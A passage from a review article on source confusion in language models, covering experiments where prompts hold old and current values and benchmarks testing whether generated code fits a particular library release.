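The remaining obstacle is that outside researchers can neither count the copies of each version in most frontier models' training data nor inspect the models' activations, so they have to judge source confusion from the models' answers. *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), which Ai2, the developer of the Olmo models, published about the *Dated Data* study, quotes Marone on the difference that open data made. The team ran the same analysis on some closed models but could not check the results against the training data.

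## Experiments with several versions in one prompt

Researchers control everything in a prompt, which is not true of most training data. If the prompt contains both the old values and the current one, stale knowledge from training cannot explain an outdated answer. The simplest experiments use bare lists of changing values and are modelled on tests of interference in human memory. Others use conversations, activity logs and passages from Wikipedia.

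### A stream of overwritten values

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested models for proactive interference, in which earlier items make later ones harder to recall. Their prompts resemble a hospital log that repeatedly updates a patient's blood pressure, heart rate and oxygen level, from which someone needs the latest reading of each.

The prompt first names the "keys" to track. A stream of pairs follows, each giving one key a new value that replaces its previous one. Updates to different keys come in random order, though no key comes up twice in a row. The prompt ends by asking for the current value of every key. A shortened version looks like this:

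```
Keep track of these keys: visual art, tools, landform.
visual art: Braque; tools: plunger; visual art: Pollock; landform: moraine; tools: ruler;
landform: valley; visual art: seascape; tools: hammer; landform: dune
What is the current value of each key?
```

The correct answers are seascape, hammer and dune. Each key also has two overwritten values that a model could give by mistake. The main experiment used 46 keys and raised the number of values per key from 3 to 400, so the longest stream had 18,400 pairs. The task needs no outside knowledge and little searching, because the answer is always the last value listed for a key.

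Accuracy fell roughly log-linearly, so each doubling of the number of values lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. The smallest models declined fastest. Medium-sized models started with perfect scores, but at 400 values per key all except one had dropped to about zero. The largest models declined more slowly. Among 30 open models, resistance to interference tended to increase with model size but not with the length of text a model could accept.

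When there were few old values, models that answered wrongly tended to give a value from just before the correct one. With more old values, the errors spread to much earlier values, and a small share of answers were values that had never appeared in the stream. With the most old values, invented answers became common, though many errors still came from the first few updates. Repeating an old value is source confusion, since the model gives a real value of the right key from the wrong point in its history, while inventing a value is fabrication.

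### Old values or a long prompt?

A stream with more old values is also longer, so length alone might explain the decline. Wang and Sun tested this by keeping the stream the same and varying how many of the 46 keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when reporting two keys but less than 5% right when reporting all 46, so length can't be the whole explanation. But this comparison changes the number of answers required, not the number of old values competing with each answer, so it doesn't show that the old values cause the decline.

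Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, ran a better-controlled comparison by asking about a single variable and using unrelated lines to keep prompts equally long, whether or not the variable had changed. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly always right when the variable hadn't changed and became less accurate as old values accumulated. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable. Larger models, including GPT-4o, made the same kind of error when the prompt contained 64 old values, but answered every prompt of that length correctly when it contained no old values.

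Guo and colleagues offer a simplified model of the competition. A language model's attention gives each earlier position in the text a score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose the chance of copying a value equals its weight. If the current value has score s_c and the k old values have scores s_1 to s_k, then

P(current) = e^(s_c/T) / (e^(s_c/T) + e^(s_1/T) + … + e^(s_k/T))

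where T controls how much a difference in score matters. Now suppose the current value gets four times the weight of any single old value, so that the formula becomes 4/(4 + k).

| Old values in the prompt | Chance of the current value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 16 | 20% |
| 64 | 6% |

The current value always has more weight than any single old value, but eventually the old values together outweigh it. Plotted against the logarithm of k, these chances form an S-shaped curve with a nearly straight middle, which resembles the decline Wang and Sun measured. The resemblance is only suggestive, because a real model has many layers and its scores change as the text grows.

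An old answer could also mean that the model never registered the update. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained probes on models' activations during 1,200 dialogues in which a user changed preferences about meals, music or ways of learning. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old preference, the probe gave the current one an average probability of 85%, out of 21 candidates. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 82%. Probes trained on randomly reassigned labels gave 3% to 6%. The current preference could therefore usually still be read from the activations, although somewhat less clearly than when the model answered correctly.

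The evidence about attention is less consistent. In Qwen, the share of attention on old values was 19 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. In Llama, the difference was about one point and could have been due to chance. The best causal evidence comes from Pythia-160M, a very small model. Removing the attention heads that promoted old values corrected 38% of its old-value errors, compared with 9% for removing random heads from the same layers.

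Newer models do much better on plain lists. With 256 old values, GPT-4o answered with an old value on 32 of 36 prompts even when it reasoned first, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. Wang and Sun finished their tests in May 2025, so their results are weak evidence of how accurate current systems are.

More complicated histories remained difficult. Guo and colleagues wrote warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations that moved items between slots, then asked what a given slot now held. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and ran out of output space on nine others. Both answered all 40 correctly when the prompt stated the final contents. A model can therefore fail to work out the current state even when the prompt contains the whole history. But these failures are not clear cases of source confusion, because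 one mistake in a long chain of moves can produce a wrong answer without any mix-up between versions.

### Telling a model to forget

People can deliberately set aside outdated material to some extent, so Wang and Sun asked models to do the same. Late in the stream, they inserted an instruction to forget all previous updates to a key. With 100 values per key, this improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and it made GPT-4.1 mini worse. The errors also shifted, often to values from just before the instruction, as if it had drawn attention to the end of the outdated material.

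Another prompt asked models to work out, before answering, where the relevant values would be. Models correctly placed the values at the end of the stream, but identifying this rule for choosing a version did not make their answers more accurate.

Inserting a fake exchange worked much better. Wang and Sun added a question about the current values and a made-up reply 120 updates before the end of the stream, then presented the remaining updates as a new task. With 150 values per key, Gemini 2.0 Flash became as accurate as it normally was with 30 to 45. The artificial boundary evidently reduced the competition, though accuracy still declined as the number of values grew.

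The boundary works by reducing the influence of all the earlier material. That would be a poor way to handle the expense policy, because the assistant still needs the $50 limit for the November dinner after the 2026 edition arrives. *Learning to Forget* (2026), which proposes a memory design to reduce interference, attributes the problem partly to the fact that standard attention cannot selectively suppress entries.

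### First values and last values

Wang and Sun asked only for the latest value of a key. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) also asked for the first value. This tests retroactive interference, the effect of later items on earlier ones. They used the same streams for both questions, again with 46 keys, and gave each key between 3 and 300 values.

Averaged over 39 models, accuracy on first values was 94% with the fewest values per key, 73% with 100 and 25% with 300. Accuracy on last values also started at 94% but fell to 3%. Chattaraj and Raj scored each model by the area under its accuracy curve, with the number of values on a logarithmic scale. The maximum score was about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values than on last ones, by an average of 69.5 points. That average is 1.73 times the standard deviation of the models' gaps (d = 1.73), a very large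 effect.

| Model | Score for first values | Score for last values |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 139.6 | 131.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 178.4 | 170.3 |

The gap between first-value and last-value scores varied widely among the 39 models. Claude 4.5 Opus was nearly balanced, whereas o1 was almost perfect on first values and close to the bottom on last ones. The individual scores call for some caution, because GPT-5 has the same first-value score as o1 even though, with 300 values per key, GPT-5 recalled 38% of the first values and o1 recalled all of them. By the definition of the score, GPT-5's should be lower.

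Chattaraj and Raj sorted the wrong answers by type, adding results from 15 models with incomplete data.

| Type of error | Asked for first value | Asked for last value |
|---|---|---|
| No value given | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value of the same key | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| Value of a different key | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Value not in the stream | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Nearly correct value | 1.8% | 0.7% |

They describe the errors on first values as passive failures to retrieve anything and the errors on last values as active intrusions by older values. The table supports a difference of degree, since both kinds of error are common in both columns. Invented values were rare throughout, which conflicts with Wang and Sun's finding that models invent values more often when there are many updates.

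More than 97% of the wrong answers showed no sign of doubt. Most of the exceptions were explicit refusals, so models that named a wrong value almost never warned the user that it might be wrong. When models were asked for a last value and gave none, they explicitly refused in 8.6% of cases.

### Why the human pattern reverses

In the human experiments most like this one, new learning usually disrupts old memories more than old memories disrupt new learning, although the balance depends on the method. The models showed the opposite. The two results should be compared with caution, partly because people answer from memory while the models still have the whole list available, so for them the first value has not faded and the last is no fresher than the rest.

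Chattaraj and Raj suggest that the reversal comes from how attention works. Each token can draw only on the text before it, so early tokens can influence much more of the text than late ones. They also propose that a larger network has more room to keep similar items apart but is no better at choosing between them, which would explain why larger models were better with first values but not with last ones. They did not examine any model's attention or activations, and they acknowledge that a single mechanism might explain both results.

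The layout of the lists could be a simpler explanation, which the experiment did not rule out. Every list began with one initial value for each of the 46 keys, followed by the shuffled updates. A model asked for the first values could find them all in one block at the top, whereas the last values were scattered among other updates.

The experiments also differ on which old values models give by mistake. When each key had only three values, Chattaraj and Raj found that wrong answers to the last-value question came mainly from the beginning of the sequence. Wang and Sun found that early errors came from just before the correct value. In Guo and colleagues' test with two old values, all 54 of Qwen's old-value errors gave the more recent one. With 64 old values, GPT-4o and two models with around 70 billion parameters also favoured recent ones and never gave the first. A general bias towards early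 text would not produce these results. Guo and colleagues tracked one variable while the other two teams tracked 46, which may explain the difference, but nobody has tested this.

It is therefore unclear whether an assistant working from many editions of a company's expense policy would be more likely to revert to the original limit or to the one just replaced.

### False pairs and misread words

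Other researchers have adapted tests of the fan effect, the competition between facts about the same thing. In *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) measured the probability that a model gave to its answer instead of response times. They listed sentences that paired people with places, such as "The Nurse is in the Studio", and asked whether a particular pair was in the list.

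When Mistral and SOLAR correctly answered that a pair was absent, they gave that answer a lower probability if the person appeared in more of the listed sentences. When the pair was present, the number of other sentences mentioning the person made no reliable difference. Roberts and colleagues suggest this is because a model can find a pair that is listed, but a failed search always leaves the possibility that it missed one. The effects were small, so they could not say whether this uncertainty would cause mistakes.

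Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 study 980 made-up pairs of objects and locations, in which each item had between 1 and 20 partners. The model then had to distinguish the studied pairs from new combinations of the same items. It recognised at least 97% of the studied pairs both when each item had one partner and when each had 20. But it also wrongly accepted 17% of the new combinations when each item had one partner, and 53% when each had 20.

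This error is close to source confusion, because the model recognises the parts but gets the link between them wrong. An assistant that has read many policies might similarly accept the false statement that the 2024 edition allows $75 per meal, since both the edition and the amount are familiar. An attribution test made up only of true statements would miss this error. The length of the prompt may have contributed. All the questions stayed in one growing conversation, and false acceptances rose from 13% near the start of the test to 65% near the end.

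A model can also name the wrong source because it misread the content. Ranjan and colleagues tested whether a model could tell words it had been given from words it had generated, and they separated misreading from source confusion by having the model copy each supplied word before naming its source. When Gemma 3 12B did everything in one reply, it failed to copy 63% of the supplied words but correctly identified the source of every word it had copied, so its main fault was misreading. When the same steps took place over several turns, it failed to copy only 10% but identified the source of just 54% of the words it had copied correctly, so the main fault was source confusion.

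In the delayed test, reading the supplied words accurately made correct attribution only a little more likely and did not guarantee it. Without feedback, models identified the source of 79% of the words they had copied correctly and 68% of those they had not.

The same distinction applies to the list experiments. When a model gives an old value of the right key, that is source confusion if the model took in the update, and Guo and colleagues' probes suggest that the two models they examined usually had. When a model gives no value, it may have failed to find the information or to finish a long task. Such answers made up 42.5% of the errors on last values in Chattaraj and Raj's experiments, so the drop from 94% to 3% overstates how often models confuse one version with another.

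### Outdated passages from Wikipedia

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system adds relevant passages to the prompt, sometimes old and new ones together. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of this situation, built from real changes to Wikipedia.

They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024, using the kind of algorithm programmers use to compare versions of code. This produced 3.7 million pairs of old and new sentences, most of which differed only in style or spelling. Simple rules removed about three quarters of the pairs. A small language model, trained on 2,000 hand-checked pairs, then kept only those in which a fact seemed to have changed. For each remaining pair, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a question with a current answer and an outdated one. After further automatic checks, the collection had 96,124 questions.

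Besides the passages, the prompt contained the current date, the date each passage was last modified, and an instruction to prefer the most recent information. Three open models answered 10,000 of the questions. The table compares two kinds of prompt, each with three passages. In the first kind, one passage contained the current answer and the other two were similar but irrelevant. In the second, an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones.

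| Model | Correct, without → with outdated passage | Wrong, without → with outdated passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% → 81.1% | 4.3% → 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% → 66.9% | 4.9% → 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2% → 54.5% | 4.1% → 19.9% |

In the remaining cases the model said it was unsure. Extra irrelevant passages did little harm, so the amount of text was not the main problem. The scoring does not show how many wrong answers repeated the outdated fact, but swapping a single passage led to more wrong answers, so source confusion is the most likely explanation for most of them.

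The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but the effect differed between models. With just the current and outdated passages in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B was correct 90% of the time when the current one came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen2.5 7B did better with the current passage last (70%) than first (42%).

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether each model could tell which information was current. When Llama 3.1 70B correctly identified both the current and the outdated information, only 4% of its answers were wrong. When it correctly identified only the outdated information, 36% were wrong. A model can therefore identify an old version (attribution) and still fail to answer from the new one (selection).

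Ouyang and colleagues tested only open models from 2024, so the percentages probably overstate the problem for today's best models. They consider the similarity between their old and new passages a limitation, because outdated information on the web is more varied. For studying versioned documents, this similarity is an advantage, since successive editions of a policy usually differ just as little.

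### How well lists represent real documents

A list of updates isolates competition between values well, but it removes most of what people use to tell documents apart. A value's position in the list is the only clue to its version, whereas a real policy has a title, a date and perhaps a note explaining what changed and when the new rule takes effect. The lists also have far more competition than most policies do, since few companies have 300 editions of a meal limit or employees who ask for 46 limits at once.

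Because of these differences, the large drops in accuracy are a poor estimate of how often an assistant would choose the wrong expense limit. But the HoH results show that the problem remains even with fewer versions and clear dates.

Notes about changes can also confuse models, because they often repeat the old rule. In one of Guo and colleagues' dialogues, a user chose "reading" as their preferred way to learn and later mentioned that "visual" was an earlier choice and no longer current. Qwen2.5-7B still answered "visual". Across many such dialogues, moving the mention of the old choice closer to the question raised the rate of outdated answers from 15% to 37%, though GPT-4o never made the mistake. A notice that the limit "was $50 and is now $75" could have a similar effect on a weaker model.

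The error is also less common in some tasks than the lists suggest. When Guo and colleagues examined two existing tests that follow people or objects through a series of changes, old states accounted for 26% of the errors in one and 1.4% in the other. The question format can change what share of the errors comes from old information. Qwen2.5-7B answered about 70% of 783 questions about changing preferences correctly, whether it wrote its own answers or chose from options. But old preferences made up 82% of its errors in the written answers and only 29% in the multiple-choice ones. A multiple-choice test can therefore give a reasonable estimate of accuracy without showing why the model made its errors.

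The biggest difference is in the rule for choosing a version. The correct answer is always the newest information in HoH and the tests of last values, and always the oldest in Chattaraj and Raj's other question. A model could get a perfect score on all of these tests without working out which edition governs a case such as the November dinner.

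## Benchmarks of code written for a particular library version

Most programs call functions from libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that their maintainers revise in numbered releases. A new release may add, rename or remove functions, or change their parameters (the inputs they accept). Code gives clearer evidence of source confusion than company policies or Wikipedia passages, because a researcher can install any release and check whether it contains a function with a given parameter. If a model's answer doesn't fit the requested release, the researcher can check whether it fits another release or none.

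A project's files also often specify which library versions it uses. Python projects commonly include a file called requirements.txt, which can "pin" each library to an exact version. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) examined about 70,000 of these files and found that many pinned versions were well behind the latest release. Code for such a project needs to match the older version.

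### From deprecated calls to tests that run the code

The first studies counted calls to deprecated functions, which a library's maintainers advise against using and often plan to remove. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such study found deprecated-call rates of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries. Human programmers also leave many deprecated calls in their code, eventually replacing only 22%, according to a finding cited in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025), which edits models to correct these calls. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) tries to make models unlearn deprecated calls. VersiCode, a 2024 benchmark, asked for code that fitted a stated version, but mostly scored answers by matching text. GitChameleon, from the same year, ran the code, but had only 116 problems with one test each.

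*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) is a larger and more thorough successor to GitChameleon, with 328 problems about documented changes in 26 Python libraries. Each prompt names the required version, and hidden tests run the model's answer with that version installed. In one problem, a plotting function had to work with version 0.13.0 of Seaborn, a charting library. GPT-4o mini used the parameter `bw`, which that version had deprecated in favour of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

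The researchers chose releases from 2014 to 2023 so that most would fall within the models' training periods, which makes wrong answers less likely to come from outdated knowledge. The largest models still solved only about half of the problems, with OpenAI's o1 highest at 51.2%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised o3-mini's score from 45.1% to 50.9% but lowered o1's to 41.2%. Providing retrieved documentation raised GPT-4.1's score from 48.5% to 58.5%.

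These scores count every failed program, including those with ordinary programming mistakes. The benchmark has no matching set of problems about functions that stayed the same across versions, so it can't show how many failures come from version differences. The newest models in the study date from mid-2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

### How LibEvoBench looks up each answer

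Cipollone and colleagues added the missing comparison, covering 29 releases of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, three libraries for machine learning and numerical work. For each release, they checked the official documentation index and installed the library to see what it contained. They counted a function as present only if both sources agreed, which left 3.4% of the entries undecided. If a function disappeared from the documentation but still ran, they treated it as deprecated and therefore absent.

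The resulting records cover about 11,400 functions and similar items. A stable function has the same signature (its full list of parameters) in every release the benchmark covers. An evolving function appears, disappears or changes its signature at some point. Evolving functions make up between 33% and 71% of each library.

The benchmark has about 124,000 questions, divided into three tasks. In API calling, the model fills in a missing function call in real code from a project that pins the library. In API identification, it gets a description of a function, with the name removed, and has to supply the name. In signature recall, it gets the function's name and a version number and has to write out the signature from memory. ("API" is the usual term for the parts of a library that other programs can call.)

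For API calling, Cipollone and colleagues used four kinds of prompt.

| Level | Information in the prompt | What the model must supply |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The surrounding code | The function's name |
| L1 | The code and a description of the function | The function's name |
| L2 | The code, the description and the required version | The function's name |
| L3 | The code, the function's name and the required version | The parameters |

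A lookup then sorts each answer into one of four categories. A correct answer matches the function that the original programmer used. An invalid answer exists in the requested release but is the wrong function for the task. An anachronistic answer exists only in other releases, and an unknown answer exists in none of the releases covered. Parameters have the same categories except "invalid". The unknown category corresponds roughly to fabrication, although a few functions accept parameters that their signatures don't list.

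The lookup is objective, but when a model gives an old parameter, the lookup can't show whether the model ever learned the new signature. It therefore can't always distinguish source confusion from outdated knowledge.

### The SEUS score

Cipollone and colleagues combine the results into the Software Evolution Understanding Score, or SEUS. For each release v, S_v is the model's score on stable functions and E_v is its score on evolving ones. They combine the two with a harmonic mean:

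B_v = 2·S_v·E_v / (S_v + E_v)

A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two numbers than an ordinary average is. Scores of 100 and 50 give 66.7 instead of 75, so a model can't hide poor results on evolving functions behind good results on stable ones. For each library and task, the score is then

mean of B_v − 0.5 × (standard deviation of E_v) − 0.5 × A

where A is the percentage of answers about evolving functions that are anachronistic. The standard deviation measures how much the model's accuracy varies between releases. SEUS is the average of these scores over all libraries and tasks.

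GPT-4.1, for example, has an average B_v of 76.6. Its scores on evolving functions have a standard deviation of 9.0, which lowers its SEUS by 4.5 points. The penalty for anachronisms is 1.5 points, which implies an anachronism rate of about 3%. Its SEUS is therefore 76.6 − 4.5 − 1.5 = 70.6.

The table gives the best model from each of the four families tested, plus GPT-5.5.

| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions | Share of stable score kept | SEUS |
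|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 94.1% | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 93.5% | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 92.4% | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 89.4% | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 85.9% | 67.9 |

SEUS mainly measures how well a model recalls functions, and only slightly measures source confusion. GPT-5.4 is 33.4 points ahead of Qwen3.5 35B, the lowest-scoring of the 13 models, but the anachronism penalty accounts for only 0.8 of those points. The score can also give credit for knowledge that isn't specific to a version. Successive signatures of a function often share most of their parameters, so a model that always recited the same signature could score well on every release.

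### Weaker results on newer releases

Accuracy on stable functions was almost the same for every release. On evolving functions, it was close to that level for the oldest releases but then declined, and the gaps were largest for the newest releases. Larger Qwen3.5 models scored higher overall, but their accuracy declined at nearly the same rate as that of smaller ones. The pattern was the same for three more libraries, including the web framework Django.

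Stale knowledge explains part of the decline. Models with training cutoffs between the releases tested lost 4.8 points on evolving functions over the releases before their cutoff, and a further 8.3 points after it. But GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also showed a growing gap, even though their cutoffs are later than every release in the benchmark.

Cipollone and colleagues attribute the remaining decline to how much code used each release by the time of training. That would fit the evidence from Wikipedia, where old copies outnumbered new ones. However, the evolving functions in a new release include newly added ones. Few programs use these yet, so a model may do badly on them because they are rare, even if it never confuses two versions.

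The main tests didn't let models reason before answering, so Cipollone and colleagues repeated the PyTorch tests on three models with reasoning turned on. The table shows the percentage-point gap between stable and evolving functions at the oldest and newest releases.

| Model | Gap without reasoning | Gap with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.5 → 24.8 | 5.2 → 21.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.5 → 20.2 | 5.5 → 17.8 |
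| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6 → 11.5 | 4.7 → 10.9 |

Reasoning slightly narrowed the gap at both ends, but the gap still widened by nearly the same amount. The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for 16,444 of the PyTorch questions, all of which stated the version, but it never used the tool. A coding agent that can inspect the installed library might do better, though the project's own notes may also be out of date.

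### Naming the version

In the API calling task, adding a description of the function (L0 to L1) raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. Adding the version number (L1 to L2) made no measurable difference.

The description that Cipollone and colleagues call "documentation" gives only the function's purpose. They removed the function's name, signature and any mention of a version. The improvement therefore shows that models choose better when they know what a function should do, not that the documentation for a particular release would correct version errors.

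The result for version numbers should also be read with caution, because more than four fifths of the functions in this task were stable, so the version makes no difference to them. The PyTorch tests provide a better comparison because they include separate results for evolving functions. Naming the version changed the three models' accuracy by between −0.1 and +1.6 points without reasoning, and raised it by 1.7 to 2.8 points with reasoning.

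Models also rarely chose a function from the wrong release, so the version number had few such errors to correct. When GPT-5.1 chose among evolving PyTorch functions at L2, 15.1% of its answers were invalid and 15.9% were unknown, but only 0.5% were anachronistic. Across all models and libraries, the anachronistic share never exceeded 2.5%. Cipollone and colleagues suggest that models fall back on common functions that exist in most releases, so a lack of version-specific knowledge seldom produces a visible anachronism.

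### Anachronistic parameters

The mix-ups are easier to see in signature recall, where the model has to list every parameter. For functions whose signatures had changed, generally 6% to 14% of the parameters the models listed were found only in other versions. The best models did somewhat better, and GPT-5.4's share ranged from 3.7% to 6.4% depending on the library.

| Model and library | Correct | Anachronistic | Unknown |
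|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, PyTorch | 61.5% | 12.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.5, PyTorch | 87.1% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.1, NumPy | 83.9% | 6.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5, NumPy | 89.9% | 4.0% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.1, SciPy | 59.9% | 10.7% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.5, SciPy | 79.3% | 4.5% | 16.2% |

On PyTorch, the rate of unknown parameters fell by three quarters between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, while the anachronistic rate fell by only about half. As a result, nearly half of GPT-5.5's wrong PyTorch parameters belong to another release. The anachronistic share of wrong parameters stayed at about 40% on NumPy and fell slightly on SciPy, so only the PyTorch results give any sign that fabrication is easier to train away than source confusion.

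Anachronistic parameters were much rarer when models filled in calls in real code (L3), at 0.6% to 2.6%. Programmers seldom need every parameter, and the models tended to leave out those they were less sure of. The signature test therefore overstates how often version errors would appear in a working program, and is better evidence of what a model has stored about different releases.

### The same task under old and new releases

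*Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues, 2026) introduces VersionExec, a benchmark that runs code under two sets of library releases to test whether it works, which a lookup can't show. Its 316 tasks use 13 libraries whose behaviour or functions have changed. For example, the old environment has version 1.3.5 of Pandas, a library for data tables, and the new one has version 2.0.3. Even the new releases are several years old, so outdated knowledge is unlikely to explain a model's failures.

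The table shows how often a model's first attempt passed the tests, without and with the library's version in the prompt.

| Model | Old releases, version not named → named | New releases, version not named → named |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.7% → 26.5% | 34.8% → 35.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.7% → 28.6% | 36.8% → 36.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.5% → 35.3% | 41.4% → 44.3% |

Naming the version in the prompt helped a little more than in LibEvoBench, especially for Kimi K2.5, but every model still scored lower on the old releases than on the new ones. Without a version in the prompt, all three models scored about 10 points higher on the new releases. They seem to write code for a version close to the new releases by default.

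How Le-Anh and colleagues selected the tasks probably contributed to this difference. They searched the new releases for functions that would fail or behave differently under the old ones. They then had GPT-5.4 attempt each task and dropped those where its answer passed in both environments. Some of the remaining tasks could be difficult in any version, which would lower all the scores. When the prompt named no version, 56% of the recorded errors were failed checks on a program's results, not missing functions or unaccepted parameters. Such a check can fail because of a change in the library's behaviour or an ordinary bug.

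### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models are "version-oblivious" because they did not acquire separate knowledge of each release during training. The models may instead have learned the differences but fail to use them when writing code.

The best evidence that the models lacked knowledge is that naming a version in the prompt changed their answers without making them more accurate. If they had learned the right information and were only ignoring the version number, their accuracy should have improved once they took it into account. The weak results on new releases, which had the least code to learn from, and the large number of unknown parameters also suggest gaps in what the models learned.

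The effects of reasoning give some support to both explanations. Reasoning left most of the gap, as one would expect if the models lacked the facts. But it helped more with evolving functions than with stable ones, and it made the version number slightly more useful. Reasoning adds no new text about the library, so the models must have known some facts they weren't using. Kimi K2.5's improvement on VersionExec also suggests unused knowledge, because the prompt gave only the release's name and number.

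In GitChameleon 2.0, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 44.2% to 68.0% when Misra and colleagues showed it the error message from a failed test and let it try again. This improvement doesn't show that the model already had the knowledge it needed but failed to use it, because an error message can supply the missing information. In the Seaborn example, the message included the names to use, `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

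A model that writes code for the wrong library version may never have learned the right version, or may have learned it and failed to use it. Experiments in which networks stored two conflicting facts make the second explanation plausible, but those networks saw each fact many times in training, and a parameter added in a recent release may not have appeared as often. Both probably happen, with missing knowledge more common for rare functions and unused knowledge more common for well-known changes. Researchers could test this by showing a model both signatures of a function and asking which release each belongs to. If it answered correctly but still wrote code with the wrong signature, its error would be in selecting a version rather than in attributing signatures to releases.

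### Documentation that contradicts memory

Putting the documentation for a release in the prompt should help a model that doesn't know about that release. Ashik and colleagues tested this with 270 changes to Python libraries, all released after December 2023, which is later than the training cutoffs of most of the models. Of these, 45 deprecated or removed a function, 128 modified one and 97 added one. They asked 11 models, including GPT-4o mini and versions of CodeLlama and DeepSeek, to write a short program that used the updated function correctly.

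With only a brief description of the change, the models at least partly followed the update in 74.6% of cases. Of the programs that did so, 42.6% ran in the updated library. Adding the full documentation raised that share to 66.4%. Prompting the models to reason first or check their own code raised it by about 11 points, with checking contributing more.

When a model didn't follow the update, it used the old function in 16.4% of cases and omitted the required one in 42.1%. Incorrect parameters caused 26.6% of the failures among programs that followed the update but didn't run. Memory of an old version therefore explains only some of the errors, and it can't directly explain failures with the 97 new functions, which have no earlier version. The models are weak by current standards, so the study is better evidence that documentation can fail than of how often it fails now.

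VersionExec gives a similar result with somewhat newer models. Documentation for the right release raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 26.7% to 30.8% on the old releases but slightly lowered Kimi K2.5's score on the new ones. In one task, gpt-oss-120b had Seaborn's official documentation and still called `histplot`, which the old release lacked. When Le-Anh and colleagues gave it code from the installed library instead, it used `distplot`, which worked.

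### Which versions models choose

Users often don't say which release they have. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and let the models choose which library releases to use. One prompt format asked for the version number in a comment beside each library, and the other asked for a requirements.txt file with version numbers.

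GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of the libraries in comments but for only 6% in requirements files. When a requirements file gives no version, the installer normally picks the latest compatible release, which may not be the one the model's code was written for.

When models did choose a version, they often chose the same one. In the comments, 75% of the version numbers for Requests, a library for fetching web pages, were 2.31.0, although the library has had more than 50 releases. For NumPy, 43% were 1.24.3. Models would be expected to produce this pattern if they gave the version that appeared most often in their training data.

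The models also chose old releases. Depending on the model, the median choice came out 9 to 31 months before the training cutoff. Both extremes are doubtful because they depend on cutoffs that Wang and colleagues got by asking the models. For GPT-5.4, which has a published cutoff, the gap was about 16 months. The questions may also have influenced the choices, since three quarters of the questions dated from 2020 to 2022 and may have described older software.

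A preference for widely used releases could help explain why models did worse on the newest releases in LibEvoBench but on the old ones in VersionExec. Requests 2.31.0, the release models preferred, is the "new" release of that library in VersionExec. If models write code for the releases that were most common in their training data, they will make more mistakes with both older and newer ones. No study has yet tested this by comparing the version a model prefers with the version its code fits.

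In the comment format, models gave version numbers that matched no published release for 11% of the 26,691 library uses. For example, several models gave 4.8.0 for the image library OpenCV, whose releases have longer numbers such as 4.8.0.74. The shorter number is fabricated, although it is very close to a real one.

Even versions that existed often failed to work together. In the comment format, 19.7% to 63.2% of programs, depending on the model, installed successfully and passed an automatic check for errors such as missing functions. Installation problems were the largest cause of failure for every model. Some of the chosen versions conflicted with one another, and others needed a component that Python had since removed.

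These failures don't show that the models wrote code for one release while naming another. The first reported error was a missing function or similar item in 58 of GPT-5.4's programs when it chose nearly all the versions itself, and in 56 when it left most of them unspecified, so its choice of versions probably caused few of those errors.

Old versions can also be unsafe. Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of programs used at least one library version with a publicly known security flaw. The rates would probably be lower for typical libraries, because Wang and colleagues included only libraries with at least one recorded flaw. When a model named no version, they counted flaws in the latest release. Depending on the model, 72% to 91% of the flaws were public before its training cutoff, so the training data could have included warnings about them alongside the many programs that used the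 affected versions.

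## Benchmarks of revised laws, facts and passages

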